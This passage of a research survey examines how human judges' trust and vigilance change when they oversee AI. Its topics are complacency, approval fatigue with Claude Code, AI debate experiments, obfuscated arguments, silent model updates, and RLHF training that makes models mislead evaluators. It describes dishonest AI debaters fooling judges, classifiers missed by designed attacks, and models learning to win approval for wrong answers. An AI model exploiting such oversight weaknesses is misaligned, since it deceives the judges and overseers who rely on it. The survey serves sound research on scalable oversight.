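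If trust falls about 4.3 points after an error and rises about 1.5 after a success, it will grow over time when the aid is right more than about 74% of the time and shrink when the aid is right less often. By the end, average trust was 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for one that was right 80% of the time and 82 for one that was right 90% of the time. So with feedback on every trial, people ended up trusting the better aids more, even though they reacted more strongly to errors than to successes.

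Participants were more forgiving when an error did no harm. Wrong advice lowered their trust in the aid by 5.0 points if it led them to abandon a right answer, but by 3.7 if they kept their answer. Both errors are equally good evidence that the aid is unreliable. A judge who catches an AI's mistakes may likewise think little of them, although each one is a reason to suspect that others went unnoticed.

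### Predicting one person's trust

An average can hide large differences between people. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that can be fitted to each person separately. It extends the ideal learner's tally by giving each success a weight s and each failure a weight f. An ideal learner weights both equally, but most of the people Guo and Yang studied gave more weight to failures.

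If the system is right with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

long-run trust = r × s / [r × s + (1 − r) × f]

Suppose two people work with the same system, which is right 90% of the time. One weighs successes and failures equally and settles at 90% trust. The other counts each failure two and a half times as heavily as a success and settles at about 78%. More experience will not remove the difference, because it comes from how they weigh failures.

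The model also predicts that early failures lower trust far more than late ones. Suppose the second person starts with a tally of 8 successes and 2 failures, and each new success counts as 1. An error on the first task lowers their trust from 80% to 64%. After 100 tasks, with 90 successes and 10 failures, one more error lowers it by about 1.5 percentage points.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with simulated drones that reported possible threats. The model learned from a person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that, along with everyone else's data, and predicted the ratings in between. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model that used only the drones' record. The older model did worse partly because it assumes a failure has the same effect however much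 experience the person has.

The new model didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang call the people it fitted well "Bayesian decision makers". The trust of "oscillators" swung widely throughout, and a few "disbelievers" reported almost no trust no matter what the drones did. An organisation that knows only its judges' average trust could miss the oscillators and disbelievers.

The model assumes that people learn at once whether the system succeeded. A judge without this feedback sees only the errors they catch. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time. A judge who catches half of its errors will think it is right 95% of the time. If growing trust leads the judge to check less carefully and catch only a fifth of the errors, the AI will seem to be right 98% of the time, and the trust will look justified even though the AI has not improved.

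### When people stop watching

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. Participants had to keep a target centred and manage fuel in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, participants had to correct it themselves.

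The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. Average reliability was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from whether reliability varied. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of the failures.

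Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this and later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. An employee judging thirty arguments is in a similar position, because time spent on one leaves less for the rest.

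Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missing a failure does not prove that an operator was complacent. If the best policy is to look at a gauge every ten minutes, an operator who follows it will still miss a fault that lasts one minute. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often the operator should check and show that the operator checked less often. Likewise, a judge with five minutes per AI argument may miss errors because the workload is too heavy, even if they use the time well.

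### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss what they are looking for more often when it rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task like airport baggage screening. The table gives the share of tools they missed and what this would mean for 1,000 images.

| Images with a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools in 1,000 images | Tools missed |
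|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

If the same pattern holds for false arguments, judges will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI becomes more accurate. The number of missed errors still falls, from 35 to 3 in this example, so the organisation is better off with the more accurate system if all errors are equally harmful. But oversight exists partly to catch rare and serious errors, such as a deliberate attempt to mislead. Judges could become less likely to notice a dishonest argument if the AI is honest in 99% of cases.

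Part of this effect is reasonable because, as the earlier signal detection example showed, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should accept almost everything when false arguments are rare. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that searchers' criterion changed while their sensitivity did not. They could still tell a tool from other objects, but needed stronger evidence to report one. Complacency is different, because a judge who skims an argument never sees the evidence. A shifted criterion and complacency both lead to missed errors, so an organisation would have to measure sensitivity (d′) and the criterion separately to know which problem it has.

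Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test closer to AI oversight. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and can ask the user's permission before running each command. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with it on a coding task and changed the text of one permission request in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

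The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been more careless than people are in their own projects. The comparison within sessions may also partly reflect differences between people who moved through requests quickly and those who did not. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Still, the commands were visibly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than a subtle flaw in a page of argument.

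In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such habits to "approval fatigue". The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are safe and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The experiment is more informative because Anthropic knew which command people should have refused.

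### Attempts to keep people alert

Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of making searchers adopt a better criterion, and most failed. One method that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts of retraining, in which tools were common and searchers received full feedback. Searchers then kept the better criterion when tools became rare again and the feedback stopped. This is encouraging for judges who seldom learn the right answer. An organisation could use audit items for the same purpose, but it would need false arguments that resemble the ones its AI produces.

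Letting people experience an automated aid's failures can also help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained people to supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong, but the experience did not eliminate complacency.

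Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had operators briefly do an automated task by hand. Once the automation resumed, the operators caught more of its failures. This remedy suits pilots and programmers better than judges of expert arguments, who could not do the AI's work themselves.

Anthropic instead handed most routine approvals to an automated classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not decline over a session. This may leave people with more attention for the remaining decisions. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it as well as because it contains an error. Someone also has to notice the classifier's own mistakes. In tests, the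 strengthened classifier still missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it.

### How programmers supervise an AI agent over time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code differs with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

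Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and checking at well-chosen moments could be better than clicking through hundreds of requests.

But the rise in interruptions does not show that experienced users catch more errors. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. When they turn off the requests, some of those refusals will become interruptions even if the users are no more watchful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

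Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but some did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%).

The greater use of automatic approval probably reflects some growth in trust, although Anthropic did not ask people how much they trusted the agent. It could also reflect convenience, since manual approval was the default at the time and people may have taken a while to change it. People who dislike the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

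Greater reliance may also have been justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The data are therefore good evidence that people changed how they supervised the agent. They provide little evidence of whether people became better or worse at noticing mistakes, because Anthropic would need to know how many mistakes there were to measure that.

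### Doctors when the AI is switched off

Long use of an AI may also change what people can do without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, and used it on some days but not others.

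Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Their explanation is that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated, focused and responsible when they had to work without it. If so, their attention may have changed more than their ability to recognise an adenoma. The study did not measure the two separately, and it did not measure trust.

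The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colorectal cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients in the main comparison, so the researchers could not fully adjust for differences between the two periods. A heavier workload could also have lowered detection.

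With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was still below the unaided rate before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whose unaided work has already suffered. But the low rate also adds to the doubt, because if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, detection would have been lower both with and without the AI.

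Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, reassuring. The Polish study is therefore a reason to test for a loss of skill or attention, but it does not establish one. Such a loss would matter to an organisation that relies on its judges to form their own opinion when they suspect the AI is wrong.

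### Six months of everyday AI use

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. More people also described a routine of thinking about a problem, searching the internet, asking ChatGPT and then working further on the answer. Three of the 21 people in the first survey described it, compared with nine of the 23 in the last.

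Participants also attempted four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed their answer was correct exceeded the share who were right by about 35 percentage points. Fewer people thought they could prove their answer than thought it was correct. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of working with AI is now verifying a solution rather than finding one.

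The study offers little evidence that verification got worse over time. Accuracy fell from 95% on easy problems to 48% on hard ones, but people without AI would also do worse on the hard problems, and the study had no such group for comparison. Some participants left between surveys and others joined, so even the rise in daily use partly reflects who took part. The clearest change is in how people worked, though the routine they described still began with their own thinking. Researchers would need to follow the same people and test them with and without ChatGPT to learn whether they trusted it more after six months or had become less able to solve the problems alone.

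## What judges learn when two AIs argue against each other

A quiz taker who talks to Claude, or a programmer who approves an agent's commands, deals with one source at a time. In a debate, a second expert attacks the first one's claims, which changes both the judge's task and what the judge can learn by repeating it.

### What an opponent changes

A judge who distrusts AI in general still has no reason to prefer one side of a debate, because both debaters are AIs. The debaters are usually copies of the same model, so the judge also can't learn that one is more reliable than the other.

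An opponent helps even if the judge gets no better at assessing arguments. The invented judge from the signal detection example, with a d′ of 1.28, can get at most 74% right when judging arguments one at a time if half of them are false. Suppose this judge instead hears a true argument and a false one side by side and picks whichever leaves the stronger impression. If the two impressions are independent,

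accuracy in a debate = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ reverses z, turning a number of standard deviations back into a percentage. The judge now gets 82% right, simply from having something to compare each argument with.

Supporters of debate hope it will also raise d′. An opponent who knows the subject can point out the false step or quote the missing passage, which should make false arguments look weaker.

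An opponent also makes a lack of evidence more informative. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge debates and consultancies argued by language models. They explain that if a judge questions a consultant and finds no evidence for the other answer, either there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent would probably have quoted any such evidence. Over many cases, a judge could learn how often claims that survive rebuttal turn out to be true. That would help the judge tell true claims from false ones, which general distrust does not do.

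### Returning judges at New York University

The experiment by Michael and colleagues comes closest to a study of repeated judging. Between February and August 2023, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were students from New York University's debating team, six were members of the research team and one was a master's student. They completed 413 sessions, an average of about 22 per judge. The judge saw the correct answer after every session, and a leaderboard ranked judges by their average score under the logarithmic rule described earlier. In some sessions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts.

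| Who argued | Procedure | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Calibration error | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | 4.2 |

The calibration error is the average gap between judges' final confidence and their accuracy, so 0.11 means a gap of 11 percentage points.

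With human experts, judges did significantly better in debates than in consultancies. With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for dishonest GPT-4 consultants. Judges did worse when GPT-4 was honest, perhaps because they kept wondering whether they had missed a lie. The study's best evidence for debate therefore comes from people, who stood in for more capable AI systems.

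Much of debate's advantage may have come simply from letting judges compare the two sides. If half of the human consultants were honest, judges accepted about 88% of the true cases and 40% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. By the formula above, a judge with that d′ should get about 84% right in a debate, which is what Michael and colleagues observed. This rough calculation gives no sign that rebuttals made false arguments easier to recognise. Rebuttals may have saved time instead, since debates were about two-thirds as long as consultancies.

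Judges in all four conditions were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure. In human debates, those who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1 under the logarithmic rule. Judges averaged better than that only in human debates, where they scored −0.89.

### What went wrong, and what practice might fix

Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of every wrong verdict, often finding more than one. Human debates produced only about 24 wrong verdicts, so each percentage below represents a handful of cases.

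In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. Style misled judges less often. They relied on superficial behaviour in 13% of cases, and rhetoric swayed them in 8%.

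Feedback could plausibly correct some of these habits. A judge who keeps losing points after stopping early could learn to ask for another round, although a rule requiring one would work sooner. But in 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. This was the most common cause, and practice at judging would not remove it.

The judges did develop one shared rule without being told to. They typically decided strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. In the original 2018 proposal for AI debate, Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this requirement because an honest debater might misread the story and a judge cannot always tell whether a statement was a lie. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked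 as correct.

A rule like this suits debate well because it depends on how a claim holds up under attack, not on who made it. But it can mislead judges when the honest debater says something false and the opponent exposes it, as happened in about two of the wrong verdicts. At least one honest debater lied, thinking it would help. Michael and colleagues did not measure when judges adopted the rule or whether it made them more accurate, and experienced student debaters may have used it before the study.

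Participants also met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. They advised judges to ask a consultant for quotations from the beginning and end of the story, and to confront the consultant with a rival account of events. Some of their advice worked only because of GPT-4's weaknesses, such as asking it about the other answer, because it often gave itself away. The meetings also helped dishonest consultants, who learned that they could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other side.

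Despite this long collaboration, Michael and colleagues do not report whether experience affected judges' accuracy or calibration. Neither their main results nor their appendices compare judges' early and late sessions. In one check, they adjusted for who the judge was but not for how many sessions that judge had completed. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, but nobody knows whether practice helped.

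Such a comparison would be hard to interpret in any case. Consultancies began only in June and GPT-4 was added in July, so the task changed as the judges gained experience. The judges also served as debaters, so the arguments may have improved along with the judging.

The number of debates is also too small. Comparing the first 77 human debates with the last 77 would reliably detect only an improvement of about 16 percentage points or more, such as from 76% to 92%. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would get only about 92.5% right, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Other researchers could look for a large effect in the team's released dataset, but would be unlikely to find a modest one.

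### More practice without feedback

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had much more practice. The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21 after a training and test phase. They chose people who tended to agree with the others and explained their decisions well. They avoided selecting for accuracy because they wanted a method that worked without access to the correct answers.

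The questions were again about science fiction stories that only the experts, versions of GPT-4, could read. During five weeks of preliminary experiments and a four-week final test, the judges gave 3,315 verdicts, or about 158 each. In the final test they were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who answered without hearing any arguments got 60% right.

These judges were underconfident in debates. When they were at least 75% sure after reading a finished debate, they were right 94% of the time. They may have differed from the New York judges partly because Khan and colleagues capped reported confidence at 95%, which rules out the most extreme overconfidence.

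We cannot tell from this experiment how practice affected the judges, because Khan and colleagues tried to prevent learning, including by giving judges no feedback after the initial training. Accuracy in debates that judges only read ranged from 86% to 92% across successive experiments, but the researchers kept changing the models, the instructions and the length of the arguments, and they used new questions in every experiment. When they later tested weaker debaters, accuracy was lower than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, even though the judges were by then very experienced.

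That drop suggests that accuracy depended more on the debaters than on the judges. In 67% of the wrong verdicts in the final test's debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen evidence poorly, while in 25% the judge had been inattentive. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. Judges of these debates may have had little left to learn. Judges had more room to improve in consultancy, since in 74% of the wrong verdicts the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

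### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 rather than an obscure story from the 1950s, about which judges rarely have strong views. Half of the 68 American judges held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for and against the claims, one of which was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks.

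Debates raised judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancies left it at about 60%. Judges were also better calibrated after debates, though still overconfident when they were more than 80% sure. The two procedures differed most for people with mainstream views. Consultants talked them out of a correct answer in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% in debates.

Practice could explain part of debate's advantage, because everyone judged consultancies first, completing an average of 6.6 before an average of 8.8 debates. Selection could also contribute, since Rahman and colleagues invited only 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully. The debate judges do not seem to have known more about COVID-19, since they were about as accurate before hearing the arguments as the consultancy judges had been. But they may have become better at evaluating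 GPT-4o's arguments. Rahman and colleagues do not mention giving judges feedback on the correct answers or report whether accuracy changed from a judge's first debate to the last.

Comparison could also explain much of the advantage. In the consultancies, judges accepted about 84% of the true positions and 63% of the false ones, a d′ of about 0.67. The formula then predicts 68% accuracy in a debate, close to the actual 70%. This prediction is somewhat too high, because part of that d′ reflects what judges already believed, and a second argument doesn't add to those prior beliefs. Rebuttals may therefore have improved accuracy here.

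More recently, Carro and colleagues measured how accurately people judge their first debate. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar technologies, and participants' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. In consultancies it went from 51% to 49%, which is no real change. The debate judges had started below chance, and simply guessing again would have brought them to about 50%, so the arguments may have contributed less than the full rise. Each person judged only one case, so these figures can serve only as a baseline for measuring the effect of practice.

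### What AI judges have learned

The judge that improved most clearly with training was a language model. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a judge based on Claude 2 with the correct answers to a set of questions about texts it could not read. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% halfway through and 77.7% at the end. A second model trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the judge had learned something about assessing arguments, not just about the questions.

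The judge did not learn how well claims hold up under rebuttal, however, because the two debaters never saw each other's arguments. We also can't infer from its progress how people would learn. Radhakrishnan lists experiments with human judges as a next step.

Khan and colleagues also trained an AI judge, GPT-3.5, on debates from the New York experiment. It improved when they trained it on the correct answers, but got worse when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning. They suspect it learned to copy the reasoning without learning to deliberate.

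In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one language model propose solutions to problems in code, logic and mathematics, and another, the critic, agree or disagree with them. A weaker model from the same family judged the solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and problems, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. The weakest judges did not benefit because they tended to summarise the critic's reasoning without checking it.

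Judges did as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's first response as when they also saw the rebuttals. They also followed the critic too readily. In one pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit came from judges agreeing with whatever the critic said. Critics probably fail on harder cases, which would explain part of the gap.

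Julian Michael, who led the New York study, objected that this was not really a debate, because nobody had to argue against the proposed solution. A judge gains nothing by trusting one copy of a model more than the other when the two have to take opposite sides, but trusting a critic that takes whichever side it believes is often a good policy. A human judge who saw hundreds of cases with such a critic might start to follow it automatically, much as operators stop checking a reliable machine.

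In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues say they aim to produce better labels for training AI, and not mainly to help people judge. Their results should not be applied to human judges, because human and AI judges often respond differently. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judges given the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5% right in debates, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Only AI judges assessed the study's claims about climate change. On those claims, consultancies produced larger gains than debates but were riskier, because a consultant who was wrong sharply lowered the judges' accuracy. Debate helped Carro and colleagues' human judges, but it significantly improved only one of the five commercial models they tested without giving them beliefs to adopt.

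### Obfuscated arguments

A rebuttal can help only if the opponent can find the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a problem from human debates at OpenAI about counterintuitive physics questions. As Michael and colleagues summarise it, a dishonest debater can make a long argument with so many parts that neither side can confidently say which part is wrong, although both know the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano called such arguments "obfuscated arguments".

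Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and each seems 95% likely to be sound. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 36%. The honest debater can point this out, but the same objection applies to a sound argument with 20 equally difficult steps. If the judge asks which step is wrong, the honest debater can only guess.

Practice may not help the judge much here, even with feedback. The correct answer shows that the conclusion was false, but not which step failed, so the judge has no specific mistake to learn from. The rule against exposed lies does not apply either, because nobody has exposed one. A judge who has learned that unrebutted claims are usually true would be worse off, because relying on that lesson now helps the dishonest side.

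The judge could learn to distrust long, complicated arguments. But some true answers need such arguments, so the judge would reject those answers too, which is another form of discounting. Experience would improve discrimination only if there were a recognisable difference between obfuscated arguments and honest ones of the same length, and there may not be.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. However, their debaters could support claims by quoting briefly from a single story, which makes a vague or evasive case easier to expose. The employee who judges answers in molecular biology could face arguments that depend on dozens of experiments, none of which settles the question alone.

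Letting judges say they do not know is a partial remedy. Michael and colleagues' judges could report low confidence, and Anthropic's plan allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case. This may prevent confident mistakes, but it brings back the problem of setting a threshold. A judge who distrusts AI in general would leave more debates undecided, including many in which the honest side had made a good case.

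Judges could also accept only answers that a debater had positively proved. Michael and colleagues point out that this would make debate less powerful, because judges could no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it.

### How much repetition the experiments contain

| Study | Human judges | Cases per judge | Correct answers shown | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
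| Michael and colleagues | 19 | About 22 | After every session | Not reported |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | About 158 | Only during initial training | Unclear, because conditions changed |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68, of whom 51 judged debates | 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates | None described | Not reported |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 1 | Not applicable | Not measurable |

These experiments give fairly good evidence that people judge better when they hear both sides, at least when the honest debater can produce evidence. Comparing two arguments takes no special training, so new judges should benefit from the start. But none of the experiments establishes whether judges improve with practice, or whether they learn to recognise claims that only seem to have survived rebuttal. Judges could also become careless, as people do with other reliable systems.

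Researchers could test this by keeping the debaters and the type of question the same and showing the correct answers to a randomly chosen half of the judges. They would compare each group's accuracy and calibration at the beginning and the end. To detect an improvement in accuracy from 84% to 90% in one group, they would need about 490 verdicts from that group at the beginning and another 490 at the end. Ten judges could provide these by giving 49 verdicts each time, which is less work than Khan and colleagues' judges did.

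## When the AI changes or adapts while the judge is learning

A track record helps a judge only if the source goes on behaving as it did before. Keeping the debaters the same would make an experiment on how judges learn with practice easier to interpret, but outside the laboratory developers often change their models. They may replace a model with a new version or train it on the judges' own verdicts. Even an unchanged model could mislead a judge if it tells the truth only until lying becomes advantageous.

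### When a new version replaces the old one

Suppose a judge has seen a system get 180 of 200 answers right and therefore expects 90% accuracy. The developer then releases a version that is right only 70% of the time. After 50 more cases, 35 of them right, a judge who adds the new results to the old tally still expects 86%. A judge who had started over with a tally of 8 successes and 2 failures would expect 72%. Counting only the last 20 cases would help, but the estimate would be noisy, because a system whose accuracy stays at 90% will usually get anywhere from 16 to 20 of 20 cases right.

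A judge may also keep distrusting a system after a new version has fixed its fault, because trust recovers slowly.

A judge who knows about an update can give the AI's old record less weight, but developers do not always announce updates. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards its users. A new safety filter or a new rule for choosing which model handles a request counts, even if the models themselves stay the same.

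People may not notice such changes on their own. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War portraits, using search results from one of two facial recognition models. The older model returned 378 candidates on average and the newer one 20. After each search, participants compared it with the previous one and said whether the model had changed. They were right 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and 62% of the cases where it had not.

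Participants rated the newer model as more accurate, so they noticed better results but didn't recognise that the model had changed. Most searches involved a different portrait, which made the models harder to compare. Judges of AI arguments have the same difficulty, because each case is usually a new question.

An update can also change which questions a model gets wrong. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of two small language models on a benchmark. Performance changed reliably on 21% of the questions after a minor update and on 28% after a move to a new generation. Average accuracy rose, but performance fell on some questions. Larger models may behave differently.

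A change in the AI matters most to a judge who has learned where it tends to go wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers inspected 150 objects with an AI that was right 80% of the time. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting every recommendation would also earn nothing on average, so workers could profit only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

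Halfway through the experiment, the AI's accuracy rose to 85% for some workers. When the updated AI made errors only on some of the objects it had previously got wrong, such as small blue squares, workers did better than they would have without the update. When it made new kinds of errors, they did worse than with the less accurate AI, because they had to relearn when to trust it. These workers got feedback after every object, and the AI's errors followed a simple rule. A judge of expert arguments would probably take much longer to relearn when to trust an AI.

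Bansal and colleagues measured this problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained simple classifiers to predict outcomes such as deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but its compatibility with the first was only 0.40 to 0.76.

People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct an agent's moves in a simple game and then choose between its old and new versions. They warned participants that updates could make the agent worse. Participants who watched both versions play on the board they had just corrected judged harmful updates correctly only 42% of the time. Those who watched on a board that made the difference in score as large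 as possible were right 73% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

Showing judges cases where two versions of the AI disagree may therefore help. But the participants in Solomon and colleagues' study knew how many points each move was worth. A judge who cannot check the answers would see the disagreement but not know which version is right.

Few studies have followed users of conversational AI across an update, and they do not establish whether trust changes. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the conversations of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It suggests that a new model may lead people to experiment again with how they phrase requests, but it did not measure whether they also reconsidered how much to trust the answers.

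### Training on the judges' approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people rate some wrong answers highly, this training rewards those answers too.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators had three minutes to assess an answer about a story or ten minutes to assess a program, and did not know which version of the model had produced it. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their output, including more of the incorrect output.

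| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

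Wen and colleagues measured how often evaluators approved wrong answers using only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the increase. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the stories for both versions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. In the first story setting, their overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than guessing.

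In signal detection terms, the training made wrong answers look stronger by about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. Evaluators could offset this by becoming stricter, but without the correct answers they could not know they needed to. They would find more answers convincing and could easily conclude that the model had improved.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut the stories so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The model that predicted the ratings never saw the story. Under those conditions, training could make answers more convincing but hardly more accurate.

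Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two story settings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the model that predicted the ratings, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. They still accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people, but think the original experiment probably exaggerated the effect.

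One of these faults, that the rating model had never read the story, resembles a real difficulty in oversight, where a judge cannot check the facts. Hiding most of the story from the model being trained is less realistic, because the systems that most need oversight usually know more than their judges. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but they do illustrate what training on approval can do when neither the model nor the rater has the facts.

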